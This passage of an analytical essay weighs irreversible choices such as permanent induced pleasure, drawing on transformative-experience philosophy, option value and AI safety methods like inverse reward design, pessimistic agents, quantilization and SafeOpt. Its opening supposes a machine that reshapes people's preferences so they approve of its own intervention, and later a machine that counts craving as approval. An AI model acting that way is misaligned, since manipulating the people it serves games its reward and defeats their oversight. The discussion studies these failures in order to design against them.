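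A machine that optimized for later approval would have no difficulty choosing between a person's present preferences and the ones they would have after a change. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) describes a woman who doesn't want children but learns that parenthood would change her preferences and make her much happier by her new standards. If the only aim is to maximize satisfaction, she should give up her present self for the one that is easier to satisfy. Few people decide that consistently, but a machine could. It would rate a permanent change highly whenever the change made people approve of it, so its own intervention would have produced the approval.

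### Whether a new feeling can be judged in advance

A person may also be unable to decide beforehand by imagining what the state would be like. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people can't decide this way about some experiences. She borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary leaves the room, she can't know what it is like to see red, whether it will thrill or terrify her, or how intense the feeling will be. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, and calls one that changes a person's core preferences personally transformative. She thinks having a first child is usually both.

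Setting 10 might well be both too. The volunteers at setting 2 are better off than Mary because they have had a related experience, but they may still have no idea how intense setting 10 would feel. If Paul is right, this is as much a problem for the person who refuses as for the one who accepts, because someone who pictures permanent bliss as hollow is also guessing about a feeling she has never had.

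Paul argues that cautious decision rules can't avoid the problem. Under one such rule, maximin, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul objects that a person must know how good or bad the outcomes are before comparing them, and can't learn this from a label such as "disgusting". This objection seems too strong for the worst cases. A person can know that permanent agony would be worse than her present life without knowing exactly how it would feel, and maximin requires only that comparison. But maximin is too cautious, since it would also rule out most surgery and probably most marriages.

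Other philosophers think testimony can substitute for first-hand experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a mystery box proposed by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, likewise argues that a woman can decide rationally whether to become a mother by relying on what mothers report, even if she can't imagine motherhood. Paul replies that someone who chooses this way isn't choosing based on what the experience will be like for her, which Paul thinks an authentic choice requires. Losing that authenticity may matter, but it doesn't make the testimony bad evidence.

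The optimist is right that the people who have had a feeling are the best source on how it feels, and that a philosopher who has never been above setting 0 shouldn't overrule them. But in the mystery box example, people describe what they saw after they have stopped looking into the box. If they had all climbed in and never come out, and we could only hear them calling out that it was lovely, most of us would want to know more before joining them.

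One group's testimony may also not apply to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Moss that uses invented figures for childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do. A woman who plans to refuse one can't take one half as her own chance. With a transformative experience, she may not know which group she belongs to. Similarly, people who volunteer for permanent pleasure may differ from everyone else in some way that affects how much they like it, and a machine that applied their reports to the whole population would not account for that difference.

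### What an irreversible step should wait for

Even if testimony and mild trials leave a person fairly hopeful about a permanent state, she could still wait and learn more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of such waiting in 1974, as did Claude Henry in a separate analysis.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. Someone owns a piece of wild land and can develop it now, develop it later, or leave it alone. Development is irreversible. The future benefits depend on an unknown θ, which she will learn before the second period. If B₂(1, θ) is the later benefit with development and B₂(0, θ) the later benefit without it, keeping the choice open is worth

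E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Here E is the expected value. The first term is what she gets on average if she learns θ and then picks the better option. The second is what she gets on average if she has to pick before learning θ. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on her being averse to risk.

Suppose that an irreversible step into induced pleasure has a 0.7 chance of being worth +100 and a 0.3 chance of being worth −100, compared with 0 for staying as she is. Doing a reversible trial first would subtract 10 for delay and effort. She would know for certain which outcome to expect after an informative trial, but would learn nothing from an uninformative one.

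| Choice | If the state is good | If the state is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the step now | +100 | −100 | 40 |
| Informative trial, then decide | +90 | −10 | 60 |
| Uninformative trial, then take the step | +90 | −110 | 30 |
| Never take the step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The informative trial is the best choice even though the odds already favor the step, because it lets her avoid the bad outcome. The information is worth 30, the difference between the two kinds of trial, and after the trial's cost of 10 she comes out 20 ahead of acting now. Economists call both figures "option value." *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) calls the first the value of learning and the second the net value of waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a matching rule for business investment, that a firm should commit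 only when waiting costs more than the information is expected to be worth. Here, the trial is worth running as long as it costs less than 30.

Real trials are rarely certain to be right. If this one gives the right answer with probability q, whichever answer is true, and she acts on the result, her expected value is 100q − 40. At 90 percent accuracy that is 50, still better than acting now. At 80 percent it is 40, the same as acting now, and below that she would do better to skip the trial.

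More evidence can also make waiting unnecessary. If the chance that the permanent state is good rose above 90 percent, even a perfect trial would no longer be worth the 10 lost by running it. But another ten thousand hours at setting 2 might hardly change that chance.

This is a problem for anyone who bases caution entirely on the value of waiting. If further mild trials would reveal nothing about the permanent extreme, they count as uninformative in the table, which favors acting now over running them. The OECD chapter makes the general point that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. For example, a reversible trial could show whether the pleasure fades over several months, but not how it feels to know that there is no way out. Once people have learned what they can from reversible trials, this reason for caution is gone, even if a large risk remains.

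A person could still refuse because the possible harm is too great. If the bad outcome were worth −300 instead of −100, acting now would have an expected value of −20, and she should stay out unless an informative trial became available. An optimist who wants her to act now has to defend the 0.7 and the −100, and nobody has good evidence for either number at setting 10.

The value of learning is also hard to state in general. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, learning mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation they required to commit now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was over 75 percent of what they would pay for the cleanup.

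### The cost of delay

An untested state might be much better than anyone expects. The Tübingen patient was much happier at 4 volts than his ratings at lower settings had suggested. Someone who turns down setting 10 might be turning down the best thing that could ever happen to her. Caution therefore needs a reason beyond not knowing the outcome, such as the severity of the worst case or the chance to learn more first.

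The value of waiting also depends on what a person's life is like now. In the table, staying as one is had a value of 0, which is reasonable for a healthy volunteer. For someone with severe pain that no treatment relieves, it might be −70 on the same scale. Acting now would still be worth 40 to her, but the value of the informative trial would fall to 39, because a bad result would send her back to −70. So on the same evidence about the state, she should go ahead, by a narrow margin, while the healthy volunteer should wait.

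Many people are in the patient's position to some degree. Mikaeili and colleagues cite estimates that chronic pain affects up to half of UK adults and that about 12 percent of those, or as many as one adult in 17, have moderate to severe disabling pain. They also note that no FAAH-blocking drug had yet reached the clinic after human trials. Years spent in pain are irreversible too. The OECD chapter similarly notes that in climate policy, waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable costs but allows warming that may be irreversible.

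These are strong reasons to provide relief quickly, but weaker reasons to make it permanent. If a patient can get nearly the same relief from a device with an off switch, she loses very little by keeping the switch. She only misses what permanence would add, such as never needing a new battery and never losing the treatment when a company goes bankrupt. Delay does much more harm when no reversible version exists. If a gene therapy became available before a pill with the same effect, a patient in severe pain might reasonably accept it on evidence that wouldn't be good enough for a healthy person who wanted to be happier.

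### Graded wellbeing instead of constant bliss

David Pearce's "gradients of bliss" would avoid some of these problems, because people's moods would still vary, though never below neutral. If a person's moods now range from −10 to +10, they might instead range from +20 to +40. Losing a friend would take her from 35 to 22, and the drop could still lead her to grieve and call the friend's family.

The woman in Scotland shows why the gradients matter. Her mood was good, but she had no pain to warn her of burns, and she was injured repeatedly. Pearce's design would need another warning signal strong enough to make a person pull her hand away from a stove at once. Nobody knows whether a drop from one pleasant level to a slightly less pleasant one would be enough. The woman's case is also some evidence that a person can have an unusually good mood all her life and still have a marriage, children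 and an active old age.

Gradients would also make approval from inside the state more informative. A person whose moods still vary can report that this month was worse than last, which gives her doctors some chance of noticing a slow decline. At a constant maximum, she would give the same answer every day, whatever was happening to her. Gradients would also make her more likely to use an exit if she had one, though perhaps not likely enough, since even her worst days would feel good.

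Pearce's plan relies partly on changing genes, and a child born with the changes could not undo them. His supporters can answer that no child can undo her genes now, including the ones that make some people prone to lifelong depression. This is a fair reply, so permanence alone can't be a decisive objection. But doctors have seen how ordinary genes work out over billions of lives. They would have to wait decades to see how a new combination works out, and the first children would bear the risk. A modest change that copied variants already found in happy, healthy people would be much easier to defend than one meant to make people far happier than they are.

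A machine told to maximize pleasure would not choose Pearce's version, though. Moods spread evenly between +20 and +40 average +30, so holding a person at +40 all the time would score a third higher. The gradients would survive only if the machine's goal gave them value of their own or its designers prevented it from removing them.

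## Whether rules of caution survive more mild data

The simplest way to keep the stimulator's machine away from setting 10 is to put a stop on the dial at 2. But a machine that can rewire brains has countless options, and its designers can't list all the bad ones in advance. Researchers have therefore proposed more general rules of caution. At least one of these rules would relax as good results accumulate, but others would treat setting 10 the same way after a million good hours as after ten thousand.

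### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with an ordinary mistake. Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes its reward function with dirt and grass in mind, so the function doesn't penalize lava. When the robot then encounters lava, it may drive straight in if it follows the function literally.

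Inverse reward design makes the robot treat Alice's function as a clue to what she wants. The robot asks which true rewards would have made her function a sensible choice for the places she had in mind. A true reward that penalizes lava fits as well as one that doesn't, because those places had no lava. The formula is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here w̃ is the weights Alice wrote down for the features of the world, and w is a candidate for the weights she meant. φ̃ is how much of each feature the robot encounters, on average, when it follows w̃ in the places she had in mind. A higher λ means the robot treats her as a more reliable designer, and Z(w) is a normalizing term that depends on how other reward functions would have performed in those places.

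For the stimulator, let w₁ be the benefit per setting up to 2, and w₂ the benefit per setting above 2. No session went above 2, so the second entry of φ̃ is zero and w₂ drops out of the formula. If the machine's initial beliefs about the two weights were independent, the trial does not change its beliefs about w₂. A million more such ratings might justify a higher λ, but w₂ would still drop out because λ multiplies the zero entry.

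A machine that simply maximized expected reward could still gamble on setting 10, however unsure it was about w₂. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which the robot samples many candidate weights and picks the plan ξ whose worst score is highest:

argmax over ξ of (min over w of w·φ(ξ)).

If w₁ is 1 and w₂ could be anything from −5 to +1, the worst case at setting 10 is 2 − 40 = −38. The worst case at setting 2 is +2, so the machine stays at setting 2.

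In simulations, robots using this method usually avoided the lava, even when they had only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground and no label for lava. They did worse when a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets first sorted the measurements, partly because it could misclassify lava as a target.

The stimulator's machine could fail in a similar way. If the only feature it uses is the number on the dial, there is no separate w₂. The ratings then determine a single slope, and more ratings raise the probability it assigns to 10 being best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs its candidate rewards to include one close to the true reward. So the method's caution survives more mild data only if the designers allowed for the possibility that setting 10 differs from setting 2 in more than intensity.

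### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized agent to avoid failures that its designers never thought of. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, and follows the policy π that does best in the worst of them:

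argmax over π of (min over the models ν in that set of V(π, ν)).

V is the expected reward of policy π if model ν is true. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human expert, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, within a broad class of events. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

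(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true model. To define c, Cohen and Hutter imagine a second model that is identical to the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Call it the trap version. c is the trap version's initial probability divided by w. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio between them.

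The same reasoning applies to any model and its trap version. Let E be the first time the dial goes above 2, and suppose the ratings rule out all but two models. In one, benefit keeps rising up to 10. The other is its trap version. Their probabilities are about 99 and 1 percent, and ten million more good hours wouldn't change them. With β at 95 percent, the agent considers only the first model and turns the dial to 10. With β at 99.5 percent, it has to consider both, so it won't go above 2 by itself.

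With good mild data, designers still need caution, but they can get the theorem's protection with much less extreme pessimism. If c is 1/100 and w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 5 percent requires β to be within 5 ten-billionths of 1. Cohen and Hutter note that the agent can first watch its mentor act for a while, which can make the true model much more probable. If ten thousand supervised hours raised w to one half, a β of 99.975 percent would be enough.

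This agent is a mathematical ideal that nobody could run except with very simple sets of models. Its protection also covers only the first occurrence of an event. If a clinician once turned the dial to 10 for a minute and the reward wasn't zero, the data would rule out the model in which going above 2 is a trap. An hour at 10 or a person with no way out would still be unprecedented, but one good minute is weak evidence for removing any safeguard.

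### Picking from the top one percent

Quantilization, which Garrabrant suggested as a remedy for extremal Goodhart, limits how far the machine can depart from what trusted people do. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes the proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. The designers choose a base distribution of actions, such as the settings good clinicians use, weighted by how often they use them. The machine ranks those actions by its score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

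If the base distribution contains action a with probability D(a), the machine picks it with probability at most D(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore at most

(expected harm of the base) / q.

With q at 1 percent, the machine can do at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as the clinicians. This holds even if its score is completely wrong about which actions are harmful.

Suppose the clinicians use settings spread evenly from 0 to 2. The machine's score rises with the setting, so the top 1 percent of their settings runs from 1.98 to 2. The machine can't pick setting 10, however high that setting scores, because the clinicians never use it. More good ratings from below 2 wouldn't change that.

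But suppose that a clinician's hand slips once in 10,000 sessions and turns the dial to 10. These slips have the highest scores, so they are all in the top 1 percent, and the machine chooses setting 10 about once in every 100 sessions. At one session a day, it would almost certainly choose that setting within a year. MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the costs are independent.

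More mild sessions provide reassurance about the clinicians, but no information about how setting 10 feels. Ten thousand sessions without a slip rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a slip rate above about 3 in 10,000, so the machine would select setting 10 in at most 3 percent of sessions. A million sessions without a slip would lower that 3 percent limit to 0.03 percent.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If the designers used every setting from 0 to 10 equally often as the base, the top 1 percent would be 9.9 to 10. The post *when to use quantilization* explains why trusting a teacher's behavior can still make sense. Teachers may forget to mention some failures when they write a reward function, but they are less likely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That seems right for obvious mistakes but is less convincing for a slow injury that nobody has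 noticed, because clinicians could be causing it every day, and the machine could cause up to 100 times as much.

### Conservative predictions from a fixed dataset

Engineers who design proteins or materials often have to choose new candidates from old measurements, without any further tests along the way. One approach is to make the predictive model pessimistic about unfamiliar designs. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) introduced a well-known version. It trains a network to minimize

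(average squared error on the data) + α · (average prediction at the optimizer's points − average prediction on the data).

The optimizer's points are the designs a search would reach if it started from the data and moved toward higher network predictions. The second term lowers the network's predictions for these designs, and α sets how strongly.

If the search started at 2, training would lower the predictions just above 2, and the machine would probably stay nearby. All the terms are averages, so ten times as many volunteers would not change the balance between them. But training discourages overestimates only near the data, so a search that tried setting 10 directly might still find a high prediction there.

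A model that predicts well on average can still lead to a bad choice. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that, for some problems, no method can reliably find even a roughly good option from a reasonable number of samples. This holds even though a model can learn to predict almost every option accurately, and the best option would be easy to find if the true function were known. In one of these problems, the function always lies between 0 and 1, and no method can guarantee getting much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples reveal nearly everything except the details that determine where the minimum is.

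Qian and colleagues prove that, for several kinds of problem, it is enough for the model to be accurate along the path the optimizer takes. The stimulator still doesn't meet this much weaker requirement, because the whole path from 2 to 10 lies outside the data. Their own method, which learns from plausible search paths, had the best average rank of 25 methods on five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard benchmark. That rank was 3.1, so about two other methods beat it on a typical task. These ranks measure how well methods find better designs, but not how often the chosen designs are harmful.

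A separate check could decide which proposals to trust. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tested one on an artificial problem with training data between −1.5 and 1.5 and candidates between 1.55 and 3. The predictive model was deliberately too optimistic. A rule that relied on its predictions accepted every candidate, although only 41 percent were good enough. A standard method for calculating lower bounds should have been right 90 percent of the time but was right only 41.6 percent of the time. Choi's corrected bounds were right 99 percent of the time, and the check based on them approved 16.7 percent of the candidates, almost all of them good.

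Choi made the test easier by writing the model's uncertainty by hand, with a bump almost exactly where the model overestimated most. A real machine's uncertainty wouldn't usually show where its errors were.

Choi's check can also become less cautious as mild data accumulate. It weights each past case and the new candidate by e^(score/T), where the temperature T describes how strongly the search favors high scores. The check does not approve a candidate that has more than 10 percent of the total weight. Suppose T is 1, the scores come from the straight line fitted to the volunteers' ratings, and the true benefit is x − 0.02x³. With 10,000 ratings for calibration, setting 10 has 27 percent of the weight, so the check does not approve it. With 100,000, its share falls to 3.6 percent, and the simplest version of the check certifies a benefit of at least 7.8, although the true benefit is −10.

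Choi's theorem applies only to candidates that could have appeared in the original data, and setting 10 couldn't have, so this isn't an error in the theorem. But a company that ran the calculation without checking that condition would see its caution disappear because good mild trials had accumulated, which is exactly the reason the optimist gives. A version in which uncertainty grew with distance would be safer, but someone would have to decide how fast it grows.

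### Testing one certified step at a time

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, give a rule, SafeOpt, that lets a machine extend the tested range itself. It starts from settings that people already know are safe. It certifies a new setting x′ if, for some certified setting x,

ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.

Here ℓ(x) is a lower bound on the benefit at x, L is the steepest slope the benefit curve could have, and h is the lowest acceptable benefit. The machine tests certified settings, updates its bounds, and certifies more.

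Suppose the ratings show that the benefit at setting 2 is at least 1.9, and that h is 0. If the designers assume that L is 1, the rule certifies settings up to 3.9. But if benefit follows the earlier example, rising by 1 per setting up to setting 3 and then falling by 5 per setting, the benefit at 3.9 is −1.5. The table shows what happens under different assumptions if the machine goes to the edge of the certified range each time and its lower bound is 0.1 below the true benefit.

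| Assumed L | First step | True benefit there | Second step | True benefit there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −1.5 | none | |
| 2 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 4.4 | −3.9 |
| 5 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.84 | 2.84 |

With an assumed slope of 2, the first test succeeds but the second fails badly. With the correct slope of 5, the machine takes two more steps and stops at about 3.58, just before the benefit falls to zero at 3.6. By then it has covered the best setting, 3, without harming anyone.

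More data from below 2 would hardly change this. Even unlimited ratings at setting 2 could raise the lower bound only from 1.9 to 2. With L at 1, that would move the upper end of the certified range from 3.9 to 4, where the true benefit is −2. It is also impossible to determine the correct L from these ratings, because the slope below 2 is always 1.

Engineers have the same difficulty. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) says that the maximum slope is generally unknown and hard to estimate. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they knew of had replaced the proper error bounds with rules of thumb, commonly the prediction plus or minus two standard deviations. This voids the safety guarantee. The proper bounds require a limit on the true function's complexity,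 which engineers currently have no reliable way to work out.

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) recommend a variant whose safety depends only on a known maximum slope and a limit on measurement noise. They suggest getting the slope from physics or a detailed simulation. That could work for a motor, but nobody has a simulation of felt pleasure that could provide the slope for the stimulator.

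SafeOpt has still done well on real data. Sui and colleagues tested it on records of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. The aim was to find electrode patterns that produced strong muscle responses without ever choosing a bad pattern. An ordinary search soon chose bad patterns, while SafeOpt explored much of the safe region and rarely chose a bad one. Sui (2018) reports in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that a later version also worked safely in clinical experiments with spinal cord stimulation.

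Careful search need not be slow. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* reports that Bayesian optimization, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt, found good settings in 15 to 18 tries, versus 25 for an exhaustive grid search. The newest electrodes allow at least ten billion configurations, so nobody could try them all by hand.

### When a tested step becomes the new mild version

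Each successful step changes what counts as mild. After good results at 2.38, that setting is inside the tested range, and 2.84 is the next extreme. An optimist could point out that a machine might eventually reach 10 this way without taking a big risk. If every step produced good evidence, that would be legitimate learning, and it would be stubborn to reject it.

The evidence is reliable only if each step's harm shows up before the next step begins. Sui and colleagues assume that decisions don't change the state of the system, so today's setting doesn't affect how tomorrow's works. That assumption fails for a brain that adapts to stimulation.

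Suppose a machine starts at setting 2 and goes up by half a setting every day. Any setting above 3 causes an injury that takes three weeks to appear. The machine first goes above 3 on day 3 and reaches 10 on day 16. Accurate daily checks find no symptoms until day 24, after the patient has spent more than a week at 10.

Waiting a month between steps would have revealed the injury before the dial reached 4. But the designers would have to know roughly how long the harm takes to appear, and they can't learn that from thousands of one-hour sessions. They can get some protection by leaving a few volunteers at each earlier setting and watching them for longer. They should also compare each volunteer with how she was before the first session. If a woman's normal mood falls a little at every step, comparing each step only with the previous one could hide a large total decline.

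### How drug trials raise the dose

First-in-human drug trials are a familiar example of stepwise caution. The FDA's 2005 guidance describes a common way to choose the first dose. Researchers find the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, convert it to a human equivalent, and usually divide by at least 10. They then give gradually larger doses to small groups. One or two volunteers in each group often go first, and the researchers review the results before raising the dose.

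Drug researchers base each dose increase on results from the latest dose, not on the total number of volunteers. If a thousand people took 20 milligrams without trouble, that wouldn't justify skipping to 500. In this respect, researchers already reject the optimist's argument.

Raising a dose in steps can provide weak evidence that each dose is safe. Many early cancer trials use a rule called 3+3. Three patients take a dose, and if none has a serious reaction, the next group gets a higher one. If one of the three does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a serious reaction. A dose that causes serious reactions in 30 percent of patients would pass this test about 49 percent of the time. Cancer doctors may accept that risk because their patients are already very ill, but it would be a poor rule for healthy people who want to feel happier.

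Small groups and frequent reviews also can't make up for poorly chosen dose increases or for harm that builds up over days, as the trial of BIA 10-2474 showed. The European Medicines Agency then revised its guidance on first-in-human studies, and now expects researchers to set a maximum dose or exposure in advance, however well earlier groups tolerate the drug. The stop at 2 on the stimulator's dial would serve the same purpose.

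### Machines that keep learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects advanced systems to keep learning as they act, which seems to weaken much of the worry about untested states. Many discussions instead imagine a machine that learns once, from a fixed set of data, and then goes out into an unfamiliar world. When a system that keeps learning does something new, it gets data about it, and so it becomes familiar. We therefore shouldn't picture such a system as spending most of its time in unfamiliar situations.

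The original stimulator could keep someone at setting 10 for years because its learned reward never changed. A stimulator that updated its reward after every session might put one volunteer through a terrible hour, learn that setting 10 was bad, and turn the dial down for everyone else.

Byrnes makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for states that the system deliberately avoids exploring. If the first session at 10 permanently rewires the volunteer, the machine may learn not to do it again, but that doesn't help her. As an example of deliberate avoidance, Byrnes says he has never smoked because he doesn't want to get addicted. Such avoidance can be wise, but it also keeps mistakes from being corrected. A machine that never went above 2 would never discover that 3 was better, and one that had settled on 10 might avoid any trial that could lead it to choose another level.

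A machine that keeps learning is also limited to the feedback it gets. If it counts craving as approval, every session at setting 10 will reinforce that mistake, and the setting will become familiar to the machine while still being bad for the person. Byrnes himself warns that continued learning can fit a system's motives too closely to its reward signal, including the signal's errors.

### What the rules forbid

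These rules could also prevent a lot of good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids lava because it is new will avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. In Choi's test, the check rejected about three in five good candidates. If settings 4 to 6 were unpleasant and setting 8 were wonderful, SafeOpt would never reach 8. Sui and colleagues promise only the best result that a machine can reach safely. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

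Pessimism doesn't have to stop an agent from acting, though. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while asking for help less and less often. It can even do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

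Most of these rules also limit only what the machine does on its own initiative. If clinicians ran a careful trial at 2.5 and it went well, the inverse-reward machine would have evidence about w₂ and the pessimistic agent would have a precedent. The clinicians' new sessions would enter the quantilizer's base distribution, and SafeOpt would have a new safe point to explore from. Requiring a trial takes time and effort, but it is much easier to defend than a permanent ban. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect the robot to need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

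SafeOpt's threshold, h, can also reflect how much someone has to lose. For a healthy volunteer, h might be 0. For a patient whose untreated pain puts her at −20, h could be −20, since anything higher is an improvement. With that threshold and the correct slope of 5, the lower bound of 1.9 at setting 2 certifies settings up to about 6.4. The true benefit at 6.4 is about −14, which would be disastrous for the volunteer but still better for the patient than no treatment. A well-designed machine would then settle near 3, the best setting for her.

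A good rule is much harder to write for permanent states. SafeOpt requires a distance between settings, and a year with an off switch has no obvious distance from a year without one. The pessimistic agent's protection might lapse after a single permanent case that began well. A stricter rule could require decades of results, but those results would have to come from first subjects who can't withdraw.
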